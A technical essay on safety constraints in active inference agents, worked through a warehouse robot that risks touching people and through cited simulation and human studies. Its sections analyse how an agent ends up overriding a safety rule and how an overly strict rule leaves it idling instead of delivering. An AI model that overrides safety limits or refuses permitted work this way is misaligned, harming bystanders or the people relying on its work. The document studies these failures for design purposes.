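The last column gives distances as a fraction of each need's full range. Better signals clearly improved survival, while the benefit of stronger preferences alone was uncertain. Better signals made the animal more certain of its needs, though only by about 0.0014 nats on average, and hardly changed how close it came to dying. Stronger preferences kept it further from the limits but had no clear effect on its uncertainty. Both cut the share of steps the animal spent with two needs near their limits at once from about 2% to less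 than 0.1%.

The first intervention changed both the signals and the reliability that the animal attributed to them, so the experiment doesn't establish that accurate sensing matters more than strong preferences. In a variant on six of the layouts, the researchers changed only the attributed reliability, and survival still rose by 0.33. The animal's beliefs about its senses therefore affected its survival even when the senses themselves were no better.

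In a separate set of longer runs, Grimbly and colleagues also compared the models that the animals learned. Stronger preferences reduced the fraction of need levels an animal visited by 7 to 12 percentage points. For the levels it visited, its model of the signals was slightly better than the baseline animal's, with the probability of the right signal up by 0.008. Averaged over all levels, however, the model was worse by 0.02 to 0.04, because the animal had learned little about the levels it rarely saw. Better signals caused no comparable decline. The preferences were not part of the learning rule, so they affected the model only through the animal's behavior.

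One prediction failed. Stronger preferences had raised survival by 0.36 on the five original layouts where the baseline animal did worst, and lowered it by 0.11 on the other six. The researchers had noticed this pattern only after looking at the results, so they tested it on 72 new layouts. They sorted these by difficulty and fixed the analysis before the test, and they averaged the effect of preferences over animals with and without better signals.

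| New layouts | Effect of stronger preferences on survival |
|---|---|
| 24 hardest | −0.008 |
| 24 in the middle | +0.059 |
| 24 easiest | +0.190 |

The predicted benefit on hard layouts did not appear, and the largest gains came on the easiest ones. The layouts were only roughly sorted by difficulty, since the baseline animal survived for the same 8.3% of the episode on 51 of the 72. Over all 72, stronger preferences raised survival by 0.08 on average, and better signals raised it by 0.08 to 0.15. Together they raised it by more than the sum of their separate effects. This is consistent with the warehouse robot example, where the penalty for a violation is a product of preference and prediction, but Grimbly and colleagues say the result doesn't show how the two mechanisms combine.

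The study covers one small task and an animal that plans only three steps ahead. It tests a safety constraint only indirectly, since the changing preferences concerned food and water, not the lethal limits, and none of them directly protected oxygen. Its finding about learning seems more likely to apply elsewhere, because any agent that learns from experience will learn less about places it avoids.

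### What an agent never learns about the places it avoids

A constraint that works keeps the agent away from violations, and so from the experience that would correct its estimate of their risk. Once the warehouse robot settles on the slow route, it stops collecting data about the fast one, so if it has overestimated the fast route's risk, it will probably never find out. A robot that has underestimated the risk will keep taking the fast route and will learn the actual risk from the times it touches people.

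Even a correct estimate can go out of date. Suppose the fast route's risk rises from 5% to 20% because the warehouse moves its packing tables there. The robot has been using the slow route for months, so it still believes the risk is 5%. Then an urgent parcel makes punctuality worth 2 nats. With a gap of 36.8 nats, the robot penalizes the fast route by 1.8 nats for its extra risk and takes it. At the true risk, the penalty would have been 7.3 nats, and the robot would have stayed on the slow route.

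A bonus for learning about the world may not be enough to prevent this. The agents in the grid had such a bonus, but those with the most detailed goals still learned less about their surroundings. In the foraging study, no animal was rewarded for improving its model of its own body, so the study can't show how much such a reward would have helped. As *Structure learning enhances concept formation in synthetic Active Inference agents* points out, the scores add as logarithms, so information makes a plan attractive only if the plan also does reasonably well on the agent's preferences. The sharper the prohibition, the less curiosity can bring the agent near the forbidden outcome.

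A robot that is prohibited from hurting people should not test its estimate of the risk by driving at them. The data would have to come from elsewhere, such as a simulator, trials with dummies or the records of human drivers, and someone would have to keep the data up to date for routes that the robot no longer uses.

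## When does the agent override a safety constraint?

A warehouse robot with an accurate model, reliable sensors and a log-preference gap that outweighs punctuality can still take the fast route. Curiosity can make that route more attractive, and sampling from a softmax sometimes selects a plan that scores badly. Harm can also build up over many trips, occur after the last step of the plan, or weaken the preference that was meant to prevent it.

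### Curiosity about a dangerous option

With a perfectly reliable bumper, the robot gains 0.19 nats more information from the fast route than from the slow one. This raises the gap needed to keep it off the fast route from 20.4 to 24.3 nats.

This information is useless to the robot because the bumper registers a contact only after the robot has hit someone. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) compares information gain with the value of information in decision theory, which is the reward a decision maker would give up to have the information before choosing. By that measure, information about a collision has no value if no later choice depends on it. Expected free energy, however, counts every change in belief, whether or not the agent can use it.

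Wei nevertheless justifies the information term. The standard scheme scores a plan as if the agent would learn nothing along the way, and the bonus for information partly corrects that mistake. Sophisticated inference, the recursive version, already takes future observations into account but still adds the bonus. Wei warns that such an agent may collect information at the expense of its task.

Information gain also does not depend on whether an outcome is harmful. In a three-by-three grid world, Sajid and colleagues put a Frisbee in one of two squares and a hole in the other. An agent without preferences fell into the hole in about half of its episodes, because finding either one reveals where the Frisbee is. With log-preferences of 4 for the Frisbee and −4 for the hole, the agent reached the Frisbee almost every time. The two squares were equally informative, so the preferences did not have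 to outweigh a difference in information gain.

In the warehouse, the dangerous route could be more informative. Suppose it passes a board that shows which of eight equally likely bays will hold the next parcel. Reading the board provides ln 8, or about 2.1, nats of information, which raises the required gap to about 67 nats. An observation with m possible values provides at most ln m nats, so a designer can calculate the most that curiosity could add at each step.

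That limit applies to each observation, and an agent that is also learning how the world looks may never run out of new ones. In *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) prove that such an agent can keep choosing a worse action because it produces many different observations. In their example, the agent's total loss grows in proportion to the number of episodes, provided the world has slightly more than twice as many states as there are episodes.

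Wei describes the simplest repair, which is to sharpen all the preferences together so that information counts for less. If the designer multiplies every log-preference by 10, the robot's safety gap needs to be 20.8 times the value of punctuality, down from 24.3 times. *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (2025) adds a separate balancing weight to its measure of risk. Kandemir and Çelikok point out that the core theory doesn't specify the exchange rate between information and reward, so the designer has to choose one.

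An agent that ignores the value of information can make avoidable mistakes. Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, tested planners in a maze with a reward in one of two arms and a cue that showed which. A planner that assumed its uncertainty would vanish without any effort to gather information went to the wrong arm in 18% of 200 trials. Agents that valued information visited the cue first and always reached the correct arm. *Breaking the Epistemic Trap* (2026) treats information gain as a safety measure, since what an agent learns now can prevent violations later. Its proposed objective gives information the most weight when the agent knows least, and subtracts a separate penalty for risk. This makes sense for a robot that can check a mirror at a junction before it turns, but less sense when the robot can learn only by taking the risk.

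Kouw proposes calculating the weight of information instead of choosing it. The agent must expect at least as much information as the entropy of its preferences, and the weight rises from zero only as far as this requires. In the warehouse, this method would make the safety constraint easier to override. The delivery preferences have an entropy of 0.71 nats, but no route offers more than 0.20 nats of information. No weight can meet the requirement, so the weight rises to its upper limit, which Kouw sets at 1,000. The fast route's lead in information is then worth 190 nats, and the robot needs a gap of about 3,900 nats to stay off that route.

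Kandemir and Çelikok examine the opposite problem, curiosity that fades too soon. When an agent has tried an action four times as often, the error in its estimate typically halves, but the information it expects from another try falls to a quarter. The agent can therefore stop trying the best action while its estimate is still wrong. They instead use the square root of the information gain, multiplied by the range of possible values and a logarithmic factor. But a safety penalty widens that range. With a gap of 36.8 nats, an information gain of only 0.01 nats becomes a bonus of at least 3.7 nats, twice the 1.8-nat penalty that the robot gives the fast route for its extra risk. Sharpening the preference further increases the bonus and the penalty by the same factor.

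A more selective fix is to remove only contact from the information term. The robot then gets no credit for finding out whether it has hit someone, but it also loses its only incentive, which was already weak, to leave its bumper uncovered.

In some models, curiosity gives the agent no reason to override a safety constraint. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) starts from the finding that every action brings the same expected information when a system is linear and its noise is Gaussian. This changes when the noise depends on the state. For example, a robot whose camera works better at close range has a reason to drive closer to people.

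### Violations by random choice

A softmax gives every plan with a finite score some chance of being selected. With a gap of 36.8 nats and information gain switched off, the robot ranks the slow route first, the fast route second, 0.81 nats behind, and waiting last. The table shows how often it still takes the fast route.

| Policy precision | Share of trips on the fast route | Expected contacts per 1,000 trips |
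|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 14.7 |
| 2 | 16% | 9.0 |
| 4 | 3.8% | 2.9 |
| 16 | 0.0003% | 1.0 |

A robot that always took the slow route would average one contact per 1,000 trips, so at a precision of 1, random choice causes more than 90% of contacts. More experience doesn't fix this. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that in some environments a softmax agent's total loss grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

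The agent is also more likely to choose a dangerous plan when there are more of them. If 1,000 dangerous plans each score five nats worse than the only safe plan, an agent with a policy precision of 1 takes a dangerous one 87% of the time. A lead that seems large enough when the agent considers three plans may be far too small when it considers thousands.

Higher policy precision solves both problems but makes the agent explore less. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote varied the precision in an agent that dies when its energy runs out. At a precision of 0.5, the agent survived for an average of 539 steps and typically visited 22 or 23 of the 25 squares. At a precision of 10, it survived for 4,883 steps but typically visited only six squares and spent 99.8% of its time at a single food source.

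A designer can also remove unlikely plans before the agent chooses. Sajid and colleagues dropped any plan that was at most 1/128 as probable as the best one, which corresponds to a lead of 4.9 nats at a precision of 1. This would eliminate all 1,000 dangerous plans in the example above. The robot's fast route trails by only 0.81 nats, so eliminating it would require a gap of about 119 nats at a precision of 1, or 27 nats at a precision of 16. The drawback is that the agent stops considering plans that might have turned out better than they looked.

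Removing the randomness from the final choice doesn't always prevent an override. Torresan and colleagues removed it by having their agents take the move with the highest total probability across plans. Suppose the robot's model contains three versions of the fast route, which differ only in where the robot turns at the end. At a precision of 1, each is 45% as probable as the slow route, so their combined probability is 1.35 times that of the slow route. The robot then takes the fast route every time, even though the slow route is the most probable single plan.

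### Small risks over many trips

Even a robot that never takes the fast route has a 0.1% chance of touching someone on each trip. Over 1,000 trips, the chance of at least one contact is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Fifty robots that make 20 trips a day each would reach that number in a day.

A sharper preference doesn't reduce this risk, because the robot's only safer option is to wait. The slow route is worth two nats more than waiting, so the robot would wait only if the gap exceeded 2/0.001 = 2,000 nats, and then it would deliver nothing.

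Planning all 1,000 trips together doesn't help either. If each contact incurs its own penalty, the penalties and the task gains both grow a thousandfold, so the threshold stays at 2,000 nats. If a single penalty instead covers any contact during the whole run, it has a 63% chance of applying, while the deliveries are worth 2,000 nats in total. The robot then refuses only if the gap exceeds about 3,200 nats. For 10,000 trips, the threshold is about 20,000 nats. A designer should therefore attach the penalty to each contact, not to the whole run.

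Gains can also accumulate when the risk occurs only once. Suppose a single drive down the fast route lets the robot fetch a new battery, which makes its next 20 deliveries punctual. The gain is 20 nats, and the gap needed to prevent the drive rises from 20.4 to 408 nats. If the model also includes the injury a collision would cause, and a preference against that injury applies throughout the 20 deliveries, the required gap falls back to 20.4 nats. The designer then has to add a hidden state for injuries and estimate how long they last.

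The accumulated risk of the slow route needs a different fix: the route itself has to be made safer. To keep the chance of any contact in 1,000 trips below 1%, the risk per trip must be about one in 100,000, a hundredth of the current risk. The warehouse might need lower speeds or aisles closed to people, and both would slow deliveries.

### Harm after the end of the plan

A penalty can't deter harm that lies beyond the planning horizon, so the horizon has to be long enough for the agent to react. Suppose the robot drives at 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s², so it needs 2 m to stop. If it plans only 0.8 seconds ahead, it first predicts possible contact with someone standing in the aisle when they are 1.6 m away. Even if it then brakes as hard as it can, it hits the person at about 0.9 m/s. To stop in time, the robot needs to plan at least one second ahead, or two seconds if it drives twice as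 fast.

Comparing every possible plan takes far more computation as plans get longer. An agent with four possible moves has 256 plans of four steps, but more than a million of ten steps and more than a trillion of 20. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compute the score of every situation recursively instead of listing plans, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of steps. But their program has to compute a score for every combination of state and belief, so they rounded the agent's belief about each of the two food sources to the nearest tenth. Rounding to the nearest hundredth would have multiplied the number of combinations by about 100.

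The discount factor of 0.99 per step also gives the agent an effective horizon of about 100 steps, so harm beyond that counts very little. A penalty of 36.8 nats that is 500 steps away shrinks to 0.24 nats, which is less than a small immediate gain in punctuality.

A long plan can also make an agent too cautious if its score ignores future observations. If there is a 2% chance at each of 20 steps that someone will step into the robot's path, the robot predicts a 33% chance of contact, even though it would see most of these people and brake. Sophisticated inference corrects this overestimate, but in its original form it searches a tree of possible futures that grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

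Another option, which takes less computation, is to keep plans short and penalise each one according to the situation in which it ends. For example, a robot that finishes its plan at full speed near a blind corner would get a larger penalty than one that finishes at walking pace. If the penalty is too small, the agent can prefer a harmful outcome, like the agents that favoured starvation when death carried no penalty.

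### Preferences that learn from experience

If an agent updates its preferences, violating a safety constraint once can make the next violation more acceptable to it. The usual method keeps a count for each outcome, adds to it whenever the outcome occurs, and makes each outcome's preferred probability proportional to its count. *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, 2021) used this method for agents that started without preferences and received no reward. In an unchanging grid world, the agents became increasingly confident in their preferences and kept to a small area. When the map changed every 20 steps, they remained uncertain about their preferences and explored.

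In a simulated room whose floor kept changing, the agents learned to prefer looking at the grey walls just because the walls were common and easy to predict. Agents that started next to a wall stayed there. An earlier experiment by Sajid and colleagues (2019) shows that the same process can favour harm. Some agents repeatedly fell into a hole while they had no preferences, learned to prefer holes, and after five episodes went straight to one.

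None of these agents started with a sharp prohibition, but we can calculate what the method would do to one. Suppose the robot's counts are 1 for "no contact" and 10⁻¹⁶ for "contact", which gives a gap of 36.8 nats, and each trip adds 1 to the appropriate count. After 999 trips without contact on the slow route, the gap has grown to 43.7 nats. If the robot then touches someone, the counts become 1,000 and 1, and the gap drops to 6.9 nats. This is far below the 20.4 nats needed to keep the robot off the fast route, so it switches to that route. Contacts now occur on 5% of trips, and the gap falls towards ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9 nats.

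Larger starting counts slow the erosion. If the robot starts with the same gap but a count of one billion for "no contact", equivalent to a billion imaginary trips without contact, the first real contact leaves a gap of 20.7 nats, just above the threshold. The second lowers the gap to 20.0 nats, and the robot switches.

A fixed rule can also change the preferences, as in Grimbly and colleagues' model of a foraging animal. When the animal's thirst becomes critical, the rule puts a large penalty on every tile except water, including the land tiles where the animal must go to recover oxygen. This may be one reason changing the preferences reduced survival on some layouts.

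The obvious solution is to fix the safety preference in advance, as evolution has fixed the preferred body temperature in Kulveit's example, and let the agent learn the rest, including which situations are dangerous. Da Costa and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which the preferences over observations are set in advance and the agent learns which hidden states produce those observations. The robot could then learn that a certain corner leads to contacts without coming to prefer contacts. This works only if the agent can tell which state it is in, since otherwise it attributes its experience to the wrong state.

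A fixed preference also preserves the designer's mistakes. If the designer sets the gap at 13.8 nats, the robot takes the fast route and touches someone on about one trip in 20, and it will keep doing so however many accidents occur. The 2021 study by Sajid and colleagues concludes that agents with learned preferences are unsuitable where people need to control the agents' behaviour, as in self-driving cars, unless someone establishes precise preferences under supervision. People can fix mistakes through supervised correction, but they must notice them first, and anyone who gains access to the correction process can weaken the rule.

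An agent whose preference is corrected may also not have learned enough to act on the new one. Kandemir and Çelikok studied an adversary that chooses an agent's goals after seeing its data. One method explored only as far as its current goal required. It performed badly because its estimates were reliable only for goals fixed beforehand. Their square-root version of information gain performed better because it doesn't depend on the goal. A designer who expects to revise a robot's safety preferences therefore has a reason to preserve some of its curiosity, even though this requires a wider gap.

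## When does a strict constraint paralyse the agent?

If an agent has an option that is safe but achieves nothing, a strict enough constraint will make it choose that option every time. If every option could break the rule and the preferred probability of breaking it is zero, every option scores infinitely badly, so the agent can't use the scores to rank them. If every option carries the same finite penalty, the penalty cancels out when the agent compares them, so it chooses by its task goals alone.

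### The working range of a constraint

The warehouse robot can always wait, which is safe but delivers no parcels. If we ignore information gain, the robot chooses the slow route over the fast one once the log-preference gap exceeds 20.4 nats, and chooses waiting over the slow route once the gap exceeds 2,000 nats. Between those limits, it delivers its parcels by the slow, safer route. It still touches someone on about one trip in 1,000, a rate the designer accepts by choosing a gap in this range.

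The change from one behaviour to the next is gradual when policy precision is low. The table gives the robot's choices at a policy precision of 1.

| Gap (nats) | Best-scoring option | Fast route | Slow route | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.8 | Fast route | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| 36.8 | Slow route | 28% | 63% | 9% |
| 200 | Slow route | 0.01% | 86% | 14% |
| 1,000 | Slow route | almost never | 73% | 27% |
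| 2,000 | Slow route and waiting tie | almost never | 50% | 50% |
| 5,000 | Wait | almost never | 5% | 95% |

At this precision, the slow route's share never rises above about 86%, whatever the gap. When the gap is wide enough to rule out the fast route, the agent still sometimes waits, and widening the gap further only makes it wait more.

If the preferred probability of contact is exactly zero, the robot never delivers, because even the slow route carries some risk. A finite preference is much less likely to have this effect. A gap of 2,000 nats corresponds to a preferred probability of about 10⁻⁸⁶⁹, far below the smallest positive number that double precision can store. A designer who enters ordinary probabilities can therefore paralyse this robot only by entering zero. If the program adds 10⁻¹⁶ before taking logarithms, even zero gives a gap of only 36.8 nats, which is inside the working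 range, and the robot continues to deliver.

The working range also depends on which options are open. If someone blocks the slow aisle, the robot has to choose between the fast route and waiting, and the threshold between them is 3/0.05, or 60 nats. A robot with a gap of 36.8 nats would then take the fast route, while one with a gap of 200 nats would wait for the aisle to clear, so the upper part of the range is safer.

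There may also be no working range. If the slow route's risk were 4%, the robot would take the fast route at gaps below 60 nats and wait at gaps above it, and the slow route would never score best. The range disappears when the slow route's risk reaches 3.3%, because a late delivery is then worth too little to justify its risk. No choice of gap can fix this, so the designer would have to make the slow route safer or late delivery more valuable.

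### When every option could break the rule

Suppose there is a one in 100,000 chance that a person walks into the robot while it stands still. If contact has a preferred probability of zero, all three options now have infinite expected free energy. The softmax then divides zero by zero, which is undefined. Depending on how the program handles the error, the robot might stop, pick at random or take whichever option comes first in its list.

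An agent that learns from experience can easily be paralysed this way, because its model may never give any outcome a probability of exactly zero. If the robot starts with counts of 0.1 for contact and 0.1 for no contact, 1,000 periods of waiting without contact lower its estimate of the risk to about one in 10,000. Further waiting never brings the estimate to zero, so an absolute prohibition never lets the agent rank its options.

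A large finite gap avoids the problem. With a gap of a million nats, the risk of contact adds a penalty of 10 nats to waiting and 1,000 to the slow route, so the robot takes the less dangerous option and waits. A gap this wide makes the robot rank options by risk first and consider the task only when the risks are almost equal. The possibility of contact while waiting barely changes the working range, raising its upper limit from 2,000 to about 2,020 nats.

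### When every option is equally risky

Now suppose a tour group fills the warehouse, and the robot estimates a 5% chance of contact whether it takes either route or waits. With a gap of 36.8 nats, each option gets a penalty of 1.84 nats. With a gap of 2,000 nats, each gets a penalty of 100. Because the penalty is the same for every option, it doesn't change the differences between them, and the robot takes the fast route no matter how sharp the preference is.

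That would be reasonable if the robot really couldn't influence the risk, but it's dangerous when the risks are equal only in the robot's model. A robot that starts work in a new building with counts of 0.1 for every outcome expects a 50% chance of contact whatever it does, so it takes the fast route. If it knows just as little about the routes but already knows that waiting is safe, only the routes carry a penalty, and even a gap of 13.8 nats keeps it where it is.

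The penalty for a violation that has already happened can cancel in the same way. If the designer sets a single penalty for touching anyone during a shift, then after the first contact every remaining plan carries that penalty, and the robot takes the fast route until the shift ends. This is another reason to penalise each contact separately.

### An agent that only has to stay alive

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote simulated an agent whose only preference is a prohibition. It has no task, and its preferences are flat except for a low one on zero energy. The agent lives on a five-by-five grid with food in two opposite corners. It can store 30 units of energy and uses one per step, and a meal restores 15. At each step, a full food source has a 20% chance of becoming empty and an empty one has a 20% chance of refilling.

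As the researchers raised the inverse temperature from 0.5 to 10, the agent's survival rose while the entropy of the squares it visited fell from 2.7 to 0.7 nats. That is like going from visiting 15 squares equally often to visiting just two. The share of agents that ever visited the second food source fell from half at an inverse temperature of 1.6 to 5% at 2.5.

The inverse temperature in this sweep is the policy precision, and the preference against zero energy stayed the same throughout, so the result doesn't show that sharper preferences confine an agent. Unlike in a standard agent, policy precision can also change which plan scores best in Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's agent. Their agent computes each score by averaging over its own future random choices, so at low precision it has to allow for its own future mistakes.

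The agent stays in one corner both to avoid starvation and to reduce ambiguity. Observations at a food source are reliable and those elsewhere are pure noise, so standing on a source lowers the ambiguity term by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, at every step. With the agent's discount factor of 0.99, these reductions total up to 69 nats over a permanent stay, compared with the 100-nat penalty for death in the main experiments. An environment with reliable observations on every square would separate the two effects.

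For comparison, the researchers ran an agent with no preferences. It follows the maximum occupancy principle, so it tries to keep its future actions as varied as possible. It avoids starvation because a dead agent has only one action left. This agent travelled between the two food sources 13.3 times per 1,000 steps and spent 26% of its time standing on food. An active inference agent with a similar lifespan, at a policy precision of 0.8, made 3.8 trips per 1,000 steps and spent 41% of its time on food.

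Mylonas and Moreno-Bote conclude that their alternative achieves both exploration and survival, whereas active inference has to trade one for the other. Even so, the most precise active inference agents lived much longer than the agent without preferences. The alternative is also incomplete as a safety mechanism. It avoids death only because death ends its options, so it would give a robot no reason to avoid touching a person if doing so left the robot's options open.

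An appendix varies the penalty for death itself, which comes closer to varying the strength of a preference. With a penalty of 1,382 nats, which matches the stated preference, the agent's choices became almost deterministic whenever its energy fell below about 10 to 15 units, even at low policy precision. With no penalty and low precision, they were close to random at every energy level. The stronger aversion therefore made behaviour more rigid. At high policy precision, the penalty hardly mattered because it added nearly the same amount to every action's score, much like the penalty in the crowded warehouse. The appendix compares only three penalties, and the risk term stayed the same for all of them.

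The agent never faced the robot's choice between a useful risk and safe inactivity, because it had no useful work to give up and could not survive anywhere without food. Grimbly and colleagues suggest that strengthened preferences can also make an agent overcommit to a single need, but their foraging animal had no safe place to stay still either.

### The dark room

An agent that settles beside its food and stays there behaves like the animal in an old objection to the theory behind active inference. According to that theory, living things act to avoid surprise, meaning observations that are improbable under their own model. A dark, silent, empty room offers almost no surprises, so why don't animals find one and stay in it? Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss this question in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, through a conversation between a physicist, an information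 theorist and a philosopher.

The physicist's answer, now the standard reply, is that how surprising a place is depends on the model as well as on the place. An animal whose model predicts a varied world finds a dark room very surprising and leaves as soon as it can, while some cave-dwelling species have evolved to expect the dark and stay. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* states the difference formally. The objection assumes that an agent minimises H(S), the entropy of the states it visits, but in the theory it minimises H(S | m), the entropy of those states given its model m.

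The problem can also arise in working software. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an agent that prefers transitions its model can predict with certainty. Under the conventional scoring rule, this agent would stay in the part of its environment it already knows. Its designers changed a scaling parameter so that, in what they call a wandering phase, the agent picks actions it expects to improve its model.

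The standard reply implies that the robot will leave its corner if its preference prior makes idleness improbable enough. The robot expects to deliver parcels, so waiting scores 2 nats worse than a late delivery. Each nat added to that difference raises the upper limit of the working range by 1,000 nats. Above that limit, however, even a robot that expects to deliver will stay in the corner, because contact is so improbable under the prior that risking it is more surprising than waiting. If the robot's preferences are flat over everything except contact, staying in the corner is no more surprising than delivering a parcel.

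*The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) revived the argument by objecting that the standard reply can explain any behaviour, so none could count against the theory. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will leave, one can equally say that they dance because they predict that they won't stand still. This objection is serious for a theory of the mind but matters less to an engineer, who writes the predictions down in advance and can check what they lead to.

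In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark answered that people hold optimistic predictions, such as being well fed, with enough precision to act on them. They added that no prediction has permanent priority. A hunger striker, for example, temporarily gives an ideological expectation more precision than the expectation of food. Shifts in precision like this could let a paralysed agent act, but they could also let it break a safety rule.

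*Curious Inferences*, by Seth, Millidge and colleagues, gives a different answer, based on the information term in expected free energy. Leaving the room may bring more surprise at first, but it teaches the agent about the world and so reduces surprise later. This kind of curiosity would do little for the warehouse robot. With a perfectly reliable bumper, the slow route offers only 0.008 nats of information about contact, which raises the upper limit from 2,000 to about 2,008 nats. A route would help more if it let the robot see something it had not already learned about.

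In a rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone imagined a "Homeostatic Room" with a nutrient drip, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs. An agent that wants only to meet its bodily needs should be content to stay there forever, but most people would want to leave. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's agent had something close to such a room, and it stayed there when policy precision was high. For a robot whose preferences cover only safety and battery charge, the charging station would be such a room.

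Sun and Firestone also asked how far ahead a mind is supposed to minimise surprise, since an unspecified "long term" could fit almost any behaviour. A robot's designer has to set a specific planning horizon. If the robot earns nothing until a parcel arrives, and the horizon ends before it could reach the customer, the task gives it no reason to set out.

### Avoidance in people

People can get stuck in a similar way. *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* describes excessive avoidance as giving up rewards, and sometimes important things in life, to escape a possible threat. If an overly precise preference were the cause, people with anxiety or depression should show an unusually strong aversion to bad outcomes.

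Mehta, Hakimi and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Mechanisms of Approach-Avoidance Conflict Predictively Differentiate Between Affective and Substance Use*, measured this aversion in 480 people. Each participant moved a figure to one of nine positions on a runway. In the conflict trials, one outcome was a pleasant picture and sound with no points, and the other was an unpleasant picture and sound with two, four or six points. The figure's position set the odds, from a 90% chance of one outcome at one end of the runway to a 90% chance of the other at the opposite end.

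The researchers then fitted an active inference model to each person's choices. One of its two parameters, "emotion conflict", is how strongly the person prefers to avoid the unpleasant stimuli. A value of 4 means it takes at least four points to outweigh them, so someone with a value above 6 would lean towards the pleasant end in every trial. Raising the other parameter, "decision uncertainty", makes choices less consistent, as lowering policy precision would.

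| Group | People | Average emotion conflict | Average decision uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 97 | 3.53 | 3.96 |
| Depression or anxiety | 208 | 2.97 | 4.14 |
| Substance use disorder | 175 | 1.69 | 5.26 |

The healthy participants had the strongest aversion. Mehta and colleagues had found the same order in an earlier sample of 478 people and had called it surprising. The order was the same when participants returned a year later. The difference came mainly from women; among men, the healthy group and the group with depression or anxiety had the same average. The researchers suggest that a high value in this task may be a healthy sign that people care more about how they will feel than about a few points.

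This counts against the idea that excessive avoidance comes simply from too strong a preference, though the test was mild. The points were worth no money, and the worst outcome was an upsetting picture with an unpleasant noise. The parameter also measures aversion relative to the appeal of the points, so a low value could mean that the pictures bothered someone less or that the points attracted them more. A safety rule's priority likewise depends on both the safety precision and the task precision.

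The experiment also removed one likely cause of avoidance, because participants were told the odds. Outside the laboratory, people who avoid something often overestimate the danger. Smith, Moutoussis and Bilek (2021), in *Simulating the computational mechanisms of cognitive and behavioral psychotherapeutic interventions*, built this overestimate into a simulated patient with a spider phobia. The patient can approach the spider or avoid it, and avoidance leads to a state labelled "safety + cost", because the patient misses out on something they wanted to do. The patient avoids the spider because they have learned to expect that approaching it will end in harm and distress, and this expectation can persist even when they consciously believe the spider is safe.

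Mistaken beliefs can paralyse the robot in the same way, even when the gap is well inside its working range. Suppose the gap is 36.8 nats and the robot estimates the risk of contact at 10% on the fast route and 6% on the slow one. Adding the task and penalty terms gives 3.7 nats for the fast route, 3.2 for the slow route and 3 for waiting. The robot waits because that total is the lowest. With the correct risks, it would have chosen the slow route by a margin of almost 2 nats. Relaxing the constraint would get the robot moving, but it would also weaken the protection on routes where its estimates are right.

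Once the robot only waits, it cannot discover its mistake. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes the same problem in patients with social anxiety, who avoid company and so never find out that nobody would have ridiculed them. Therapists address this with behavioural experiments, in which the patient rates a belief from 0% to 100%, does the feared thing and compares the result with the rating.

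Reassurance alone may not be enough. In simulations by Smith and colleagues, when conscious beliefs about safety strongly influenced what the patient expected to happen, exposure to the spider worked by changing those beliefs, and the improvement did not carry over to new situations. When that influence was weak and therapy left the patient merely unsure about the danger, the patient relearned what approaching a spider leads to, so the improvement did carry over. These results come from a model, not from patients, but for the robot they favour trials with dummies over an instruction to treat the routes as safe.

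## Would a limit on the probability of violation work better than a sharp preference?

A log-preference gap controls risk only indirectly. Keeping the warehouse robot off the fast route takes a gap of 20.4 nats when punctuality is worth one nat and 204 nats when it is worth ten, so the designer has to know what the task is worth to choose the gap. A chance constraint avoids this problem by capping the predicted probability of a violation. If the designer caps the risk of contact at 1% per trip, the robot may take the slow route, which has a 0.1% risk, but not the fast route, which has a 5% risk, however urgent the parcel is.

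### How the agent corrects its prediction

Chance constraints are common in control engineering, and van de Laar, Şenöz and colleagues (2021), in *Chance-Constrained Active Inference*, worked out how to add them to active inference. The designer supplies a safe region, S, and a permitted violation probability, ε. The agent's prediction q must then satisfy

∫_S q(x) dx ≥ 1 − ε

Their example is a drone that has to stay above a height of 1 in gusty wind, with ε at 1%. The drone proceeds as follows:

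1. It predicts its next height as if there were no constraint.
2. It adds up the probability of all the heights in the safe region. This total is the safe mass, Φ.
3. If Φ is at least 1 − ε, it leaves the prediction alone.
4. Otherwise, it multiplies the probability of every safe height by (1 − ε)/Φ and that of every unsafe height by ε/(1 − Φ). The unsafe heights then have a total probability of exactly ε.

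The two factors come from a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for optimising something subject to a limit. The multiplier is a price on breaking the limit, and the right price is the one at which the agent just meets it. Here the agent minimises free energy, and the price in nats is

η = ln( (1 − ε)/ε ) − ln( Φ/(1 − Φ) )

(In the paper, the multiplier has the opposite sign.)

Suppose the drone's predicted height averages 1.57, and the wind leaves a 10% chance that it ends up below 1. To cut that chance to 1%, the drone multiplies the probability of safe heights by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, and that of unsafe heights by 0.01/0.10, or 0.1. The first factor is 11 times the second, so the penalty on unsafe heights is the logarithm of 11, or 2.4 nats. The correction raises the predicted average height from 1.57 to 1.65.

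The agent next looks for the action that would make the corrected prediction come true, which for the drone is to climb. It predicts the drone's height again with that action, corrects the new prediction if necessary, and repeats this until its plan stops changing. To keep the calculation manageable, van de Laar and colleagues replace each corrected prediction with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. The Gaussian may break the limit again, so the program repeats the correction until any excess over the limit is negligible.

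### The drone in the wind

At each step, the drone's new height is its old height plus its climb plus a random gust with a variance of 0.2. The drone sees its height exactly and knows the average and variance of the wind. To have only a 1% chance of ending up below 1, it has to aim for a height of about 2.04. It climbs if it expects to end up lower than that, and otherwise does nothing.

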